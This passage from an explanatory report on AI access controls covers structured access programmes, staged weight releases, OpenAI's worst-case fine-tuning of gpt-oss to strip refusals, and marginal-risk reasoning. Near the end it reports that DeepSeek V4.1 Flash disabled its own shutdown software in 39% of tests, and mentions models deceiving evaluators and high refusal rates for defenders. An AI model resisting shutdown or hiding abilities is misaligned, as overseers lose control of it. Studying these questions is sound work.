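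*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that is otherwise favourable to the proposal, applies the levels to the early pandemic. Scientists openly shared the first genome sequence of the virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early work on the virus's spike protein could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

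The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide on this exception before anyone knew how far the new coronavirus would spread. A delay of even a few weeks could have slowed work on vaccines and tests. A rule that lifted the restrictions automatically, for example when health authorities confirmed a cluster of a new human disease, would avoid that delay. But it would also release the data when the biosecurity case for restricting it might be strong.

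How far the controls should extend is also unsettled. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, asks whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough or whether broader sets of biological data would need protection. She favours matching access to the risk. The BioRiskEval results for Evo 2 suggest that controlling data on a single species would be too narrow, because fine-tuning on close relatives quickly improved the model's predictions for a species it had not seen. Broader controls would affect more legitimate research, and they would work only if other countries with major biology laboratories adopted them, since one open copy abroad would defeat them.

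The other option Maiwald and colleagues mention is to control access to the models themselves. In January 2026, NTI proposed a framework in which access to a biological tool would depend on the tool's level of risk (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). A developer could keep viral data in a model and offer the model to vetted scientists through a service. This would suit vaccine researchers better than a filtered model, but most developers of such tools currently publish the weights.

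## Access for vetted users only: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

NTI's plan for biological tools applies an older idea called structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described it for AI models in general, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example. People use the model through a controlled service, without getting enough information to build or alter their own copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

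A model's weights are both information people can copy and a tool they can run. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information is a poor way to control the tool, because people end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. People couldn't use it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

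Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use a model and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which keep users from escaping those limits by retraining or copying the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could see what users were doing. Shevlane thought developers could try something similar with software on a customer's own machine, but called it an uphill struggle.

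### The parts of a restricted release

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give selected users stronger cyber capabilities than the public gets. Such a programme has six main parts:

- The developer decides whom to admit and on what evidence. An individual might show a passport, while a company might show its registration, security certificates and past work.
- Each user gets a tier, which determines the models and the kinds of work open to them.
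- Classifiers block requests that fall outside the tier.
- The developer monitors use, which usually means storing requests and answers for a time.
- It can narrow or withdraw access when someone breaks the rules.
- It protects the weights from theft.

According to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme, the classifiers block requests with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, for all users. They also block some dual-use work by default, such as exploiting a known flaw, but Anthropic lets vetted users do it.

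Monitoring has a drawback for defenders because it involves storing their requests, which may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is preparing an alternative in which automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's infrastructure. Until then, some customers with an existing exemption can use the models without any retention, which leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if one of them misuses a model.

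### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers have comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company still lacked safeguards that could detect and block its most dangerous answers. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model without a commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

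In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have since fixed both. Anthropic picked these examples, so they are good evidence of what the model could find but not of how often it was right.

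Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

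On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, also received access.

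### More flaws than people can repair

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The company's update of that date, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. It also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

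Mozilla's figure is the best evidence that early access helped, because it counts repairs, whereas the total of 10,000 counts discoveries. Outsiders could check few of those discoveries because Anthropic, following normal practice in the security industry, was withholding most details until users had time to install the fixes. The public therefore had to rely on the company's word when the programme's value was most in question.

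Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked only some of these by 22 May.

| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
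| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

About nine in ten of the checked reports described real flaws, but the model had overrated the severity of many. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It said the number was low because many of the reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the volunteers who maintain much of this software had too much to do. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6%.

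Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic later released more, but its figures were inconsistent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined them almost five months after the launch for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. The total had by then reached 26,153 findings, and Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421 fixes.

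Garrity measures the repairs against all 26,153 findings and gets a fix rate below 1%. This seems too harsh, since most of the findings were still waiting for a person to check them. Roughly 2,500 had reached maintainers, and about 8% of those had been fixed according to the ledger, or about 17% according to the dashboard. Neither figure seems to include what partners such as Mozilla repaired in their own products, so the programme as a whole probably did better. Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

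Repairs went much faster when the people using the model also owned the code. In three weeks, companies patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold to the public as part of a scanning product called Claude Security. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. For much open-source software, paying people to check reports and write patches may therefore help more than a few more months of exclusive access to a stronger model.

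### One model under two levels of safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered this class of model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. The company may have been close to finishing new safeguards on 2 June, but its statement gave no indication of this.

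Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, share the same base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has conservative safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 drops some of them in areas such as cyber security for a small group of partners.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement through the 5.1 and 5.2 versions, the latter of which it was offering by mid-November. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system usually passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cyber requests and Opus 5 for biology. A programmer could therefore have Fable redesign a payment system, but if she then asked for a working attack on that system, any answer would probably come from Opus 4.8.

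This way, the public gets almost the full model for ordinary work. On one test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. One benchmark can't measure how much the safeguards hinder biologists, whose questions are more likely to trigger them. Unlike the modular designs that Roland and colleagues tested, the arrangement also leaves the dangerous capability in the model that everyone uses.

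Access to the Mythos versions has also widened. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, which let business customers scan their code with the model, but a qualified person had to approve each change (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*). By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. It cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

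### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, as reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

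The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 with separate government approval.

The officials seem to have worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic replied that it had seen no evidence of a broad way to do so (TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*). Without the officials' evidence, it is hard to know who was right. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

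The suspension is also the clearest demonstration so far that structured access lets a developer withdraw a frontier model worldwide. But Anthropic had to cut off more users than the order required. American users lost a model that the order let them keep, and Mythos 5's vetted partners lost access along with the public. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality. With such checks, a future order could be narrower, though ordinary users would have to give up more personal information to use a chatbot.

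### OpenAI's tiers, from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

OpenAI started with identity checks instead of a list of partners. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most cyber-capable model to date, and announced an accompanying pilot programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers with more advanced needs could join by invitation, according to daily.dev's summary, also titled *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws.

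In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest one access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had fine-tuned for security work. It said it wanted objective admission criteria so that legitimate defenders of any size could qualify (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In May it launched Daybreak, a broader security programme. Its most permissive option at first was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview model for work such as simulated attacks (The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*).

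Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that, despite identity checks, frontier models still refused a high share of many defenders' requests. OpenAI responded by dividing Daybreak into two tiers, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for that work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

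Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. The company released it in September as its first model at "Critical", the top cyber level in its safety framework. The public can use Astra only with standard safeguards, which block advanced cyber requests. At first, approved Blue users got the same refusals as the public, because OpenAI reserved less restricted use for Red.

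OpenAI loosened this slightly in late November. Under its current terms, a Blue user whose organisation also has Red approval can now get fewer refusals from Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber, the latest specialised model, requires a separate approval as well. OpenAI therefore restricts its strongest models most and lets a wider group use the weaker ones freely, much as Anthropic does when it sends flagged requests to an older model.

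Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model it announced on 30 September.

### Chosen partners or open applications

On 6 October, Anthropic opened three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier. Anthropic's access system now looks much more like OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Further limits |
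|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Identity or business check |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 users, with background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
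| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Similar to Defense Access | Mostly standard safeguards on Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and research into flaws | Stronger verification; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

All three of Anthropic's access tiers include Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By October, a freelance researcher with a paid account, a passport and a description of her work could apply to use its successor, with the classifiers set for defensive tasks. Anthropic aims to decide such applications within two days.

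The higher tiers require more evidence, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either can still qualify, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These rules are clearer than anything Anthropic published about how it chose the first Glasswing partners.

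An open application process tends to admit some attackers, while a short list of approved users tends to exclude defenders. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them intend to attack someone. A check that catches 95% of the attackers still admits five, and if it wrongly rejects 2% of the honest applicants, about 2,000 defenders go without access. A company that instead picks 50 well-known organisations will probably admit no attackers, but it leaves out nearly everyone who needs help. Five attackers with a strong hacking model could do a lot of damage, so an open process depends much more on monitoring and on limiting what lower-tier users can do.

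Attackers who could never pass a check may also try to use the account of someone who did, and both companies have rules to guard against this. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key, and existing members had to get one by 1 October. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to use company-controlled devices and log-in methods that resist phishing. Neither company lets customers simply pass access on to their own clients. A security firm in Anthropic's programme needs a separate approval for each service it sells, and its clients usually see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

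Every organisation that joins adds accounts that outsiders could steal or insiders could misuse. Anthropic accepted more of this risk to reach more defenders when it widened the programme from 50 organisations to anyone who qualifies. That was probably the right choice by October, because Anthropic had estimated in June that other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

### Who gets protected

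A small group of partners can protect many people outside it. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. If a developer can admit only 50 organisations, it makes sense to start with those whose software runs on the most machines.

This reasoning doesn't apply to software or networks that only one organisation uses. A safer browser doesn't protect a hospital if the attacker gets in through its old, custom-built records system. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that point, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it.

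The more basic objection is that private companies choose these organisations. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. The same three companies run much of the world's computing and almost anyone would include them, so their selection is not evidence of favouritism. But a company choosing among its business partners and their competitors has an obvious conflict of interest, and it should at least publish its criteria.

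Anthropic has taken some steps towards this. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons why Anthropic might turn an organisation away. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the organisation to share its access, and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both reasons are sensible for non-proliferation, but they also mean that a bank or water company could be refused access because of the country it operates in, even though its customers are no less exposed to attack.

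The US government's role in the highest tier makes access harder still for foreign applicants. A European grid operator that wants the strongest tests of its own systems must pass a review involving American officials, regardless of its own government's view. UK AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 suggests that even close allies cannot count on access. An organisation that Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but it must apply to Anthropic again.

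Shevlane expected the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. One of his replies is that publishing a model does not spread power as evenly as people assume. Publication lets people use the model without giving them a say in how others use it, and those who already have money and authority may benefit most. His example is handcuffs, which mostly help the police no matter how many shops sell them.

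The handcuffs example works less well for security software. A small hospital with no authority over anyone can still use a model that finds software flaws, so wider access would directly help some fairly weak organisations. It would also help their attackers, which is why access is restricted.

Shevlane's other reply is more persuasive. He accepts that developers may have commercial motives and too little accountability, and proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. One version is a central service that would host models from many developers, where experts would use common standards to decide who may use which capabilities. A defender would then apply once, and a developer could not quietly favour its own customers. As of December 2026, a security team that wants the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI still has to convince each company separately.

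## Testing a model before its weights are published: OpenAI's gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot vet users or withdraw access later, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough. One early approach was to publish in stages. OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2 was the first well-known example for a language model.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model's weights, training code and data, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped the delay would keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

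OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied larger versions early. That month it said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the newest version, could still change its plan for the full model. It published the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small difference between the full model and the 774-million version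 made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

The lack of misuse is hard to interpret because the delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. In February 2019, the digital rights group EFF had warned that hinting at dangers without evidence was risky. A staged release also fails if the weights leak early. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

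*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering finding. But even if a staged release is well run, nobody can take the weights back once they are published.

### What an adversary could make of the model

OpenAI faced this problem again with gpt-oss, two open-weight models that it published on 5 August 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on one advanced chip. The smaller can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

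Developers had usually judged open-weight models by how often they refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. They therefore tried to turn the larger gpt-oss model into the most dangerous version a capable adversary could make, and tested it.

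The imagined adversary has technical skill, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the same type of chip. The richest adversaries of this kind would therefore lack expertise more than money.

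Wallace and colleagues first trained the model further to remove its refusals. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability, so OpenAI's refusal training offers almost no protection against an adversary who can do the same. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attack. OpenAI kept these versions private.

### Biology and cyber attack

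In biology, the altered model could browse the web and had trained on expert material. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the study by Wallace and colleagues compare several models with human experts.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | The altered model did better than the experts |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | All models scored between the two |
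| Errors planted in published laboratory procedures | 54% for the experts' consensus, 42% for the median expert | All models scored below both |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | All models scored lower |

The models had broad knowledge but were worse than experts at diagnosing failed experiments. This weakness matters because bad advice from models was one reason the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed.

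OpenAI mainly compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The comparison supports OpenAI's claim about how capable the model was, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights was as safe as offering o3, whose users OpenAI can cut off.

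OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its gains on a separate set of professional-level challenges were within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks unaided. The cyber version failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or stopped too early, and rarely because it lacked knowledge of hacking.

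These failures make the cyber result less reassuring over time, because better agent software might correct some of them. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can connect it to better software in 2027. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their software was simple and their training sets fairly small, so they may have underestimated what an adversary could achieve even in 2025.

### A comparison that changed in a few weeks

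OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models much more dangerous in biology. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open model then available to SecureBio. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally scored higher, by about 3 to 5 points on average even when DeepSeek's model could browse the web.

Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one open model now came close to the altered gpt-oss, though gpt-oss was still clearly ahead at finding errors in unpublished procedures. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. The extra risk from publishing it had fallen in those weeks because other companies had published first, even though gpt-oss could help an attacker as much as before.

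Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival models to be dangerous, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's case.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the altered model did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or cyber attack. This finding and the comparison with other open models contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues said the added risk was small but their measurements were noisy. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI itself, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold.

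### The data OpenAI filtered

OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from the training data. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

To test the second step, which halved the data, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the cut seems to have brought little protection, perhaps because the remaining half contained much of the same information. The comparison was designed to test the cut, so it provides little evidence about the hazard filters themselves. The team also did not try training the model on the removed documents, although this is the obvious way to attack a filter and easily restored filtered knowledge in other models.

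### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They received an early draft and unpublished details about the training data and tests, and had a one-hour session with the study's team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in procedures and created the test with unpublished procedures, which a model could not have seen during training.

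OpenAI declined three urgent requests:

- The reviewers wanted every test to use stronger software that generates several attempts and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using the test on published procedures in its risk thresholds, since it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave a signal that no other test did.
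- They wanted a comparison that counted the closed models' refusals as failures. OpenAI replied that these models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests.

The first refusal matters most, because the value of a worst-case study depends on how much effort goes into it. OpenAI's partial results do support its expectation, since none of the extra methods it tried in cyber security added more than four percentage points. OpenAI also published the disagreements, so readers can judge them for themselves. Most developers disclose less. The reviewers could advise OpenAI but could not block the release.

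### Small risks that add up

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. If *R* is the expected harm, the marginal risk of a release is

Δ*R* = *R*(with the release) − *R*(without the release).

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) breaks this comparison into six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states any assumptions. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, six omitted or only partly covered some of these steps. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that these studies had not shown how much risk open models added, not that the dangers were imaginary.

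The comparison causes difficulty when developers apply it one release at a time. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and everyone accepts any release that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. Five companies then publish models in turn.

| Release | Risk without it | Risk with it | Marginal risk | Total added so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
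| Second | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Third | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Fourth | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

Each release passes, but together they triple the risk. The result also depends on the order of release. If the fifth model can do everything the other four can, it passes only because they were published before it. Publishing it first would have added 2 points, four times the limit.

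One reply is that holding back achieves little when rivals publish anyway. If the fifth company had kept its model closed, the risk would still have been 2.6%, and its users would have lost the benefits. This argument is reasonable for one company, but all five can make it, so it is a better argument for a common rule than for leaving the decision to each developer.

Defences may also improve between releases. If better software and screening cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points after each release, it ends at 1.5% instead of 3%. Kapoor and colleagues include this possibility in their fifth step. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Programmes such as Glasswing aim to give defenders that access, but slow repairs in open-source software show that access alone does not guarantee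 that flaws get fixed.

A developer could instead compare every model with the tools available at a fixed date, as OpenAI's "High" threshold does with those of 2021. Small increases in capability from one model to the next would then add up. But a model may eventually fail the test even if it is no more capable than models anyone can already download.

Wallace and colleagues favour considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases that each add a little risk doesn't reach a dangerous level. In the example, a ceiling of 2% would have stopped the third release. This seems the best of the answers, but it works only if developers agree on the ceiling and keep to it, and each has a reason to publish just before the limit is reached.

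### From monitoring to encouragement in US policy

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered the report in July 2024. It recommended that the government not restrict open models for the time being, but monitor them by collecting and evaluating evidence, and be ready to act. The existing evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

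President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights. The 2026 framework for testing frontier models under Executive Order 14409 reportedly covers only closed models. The government has therefore continued to follow the NTIA's advice not to restrict the publication of weights, although today's models are much more capable than those the agency examined.

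Some monitoring continues. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks it had fixed in advance. In DeepSeek's own report, the model looked roughly equal to leading American ones, but it lagged behind them on several of CAISI's tests, including one of hacking ability. A developer's choice of tests can evidently have a large effect on how capable its model appears. Once a model is public, however, a worrying result would mainly help defenders prepare.

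### What people gain from open weights

One argument for publishing weights is that outside researchers, auditors and journalists can then study the model without asking the developer's permission. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which the developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than those of closed ones. But the weights alone don't reveal what data a model was trained on.

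The benefit to safety research is easier to demonstrate. The studies that tested Evo 2's data filter, for example, needed access to its weights. Open weights also let researchers repeat a study years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some research needs a model without a provider's filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a simulation of human behaviour that had to include toxic speech.

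The larger gpt-oss model did nearly as well as o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, so a hospital that runs it on its own machines for privacy may lose little in quality. Speakers of smaller languages have more reason to adapt the model, because it answered 62.4% of exam questions correctly in Yoruba, compared with 85.9% in Spanish.

Larger models are harder to run locally. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A single chip can hold gpt-oss, but Kimi K3, stored about as compactly, would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes and need at least 19 such chips. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which brings back some of the dependence that open weights are supposed to remove.

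Open weights also increase competition, because a small company can build on a model without paying millions of dollars to train one. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than other models of similar capability. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Kimi K3 took first place on a popular ranking for website coding within a day, ahead of Claude Fable 5. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip industry, on which all these companies depend.

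### What open-weight developers published in 2026

The research company SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models, and that only nine of those had results available by launch. None of the companies had published tests covering cyber attack, biology and loss of control together for a frontier text model.

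The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions separately and did not apply a main model's result to its variants. SemiAnalysis also warned that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test. There is no equivalent figure for American developers. Still, no frontier model had published tests in all three areas, and counting the variants differently would not change that.

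DeepSeek says in general terms that it evaluates its models for safety and runs simulated attacks on them. SemiAnalysis did not count such statements because outsiders cannot check them against a particular model. DeepSeek's V4 model card also describes how the company keeps credit card numbers and other personal details out of the training data, which protects privacy but does not limit what the model knows about weapons.

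Other organisations have done some of the testing after release. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests in which it was warned of the shutdown, but in only 2% when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. These tests concern control of the model more than the help it could give an attacker. Fangcun's head argued in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that open weights make outside scrutiny easier. His group's study is a weak example of this, because it used DeepSeek's public service, as it could have done with a closed model.

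In its latest safety framework, from September 2026, the Chinese government warns that models might deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework creates no binding duties linked to a model's capability.

Xiaomi was not among the nine companies, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for Xiaomi, Mistral or Meta. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the code's rules on outside evaluation apply to it, but Mistral reports mainly to EU officials and the public may see only a summary. Meta did not sign, and its own "uniquely enable" test depends partly on what DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have already published. If those companies do not report what their models can do, Meta has to test the models itself, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, to tell how much risk its own release would add.

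## What restrictions cost scientists and independent testers

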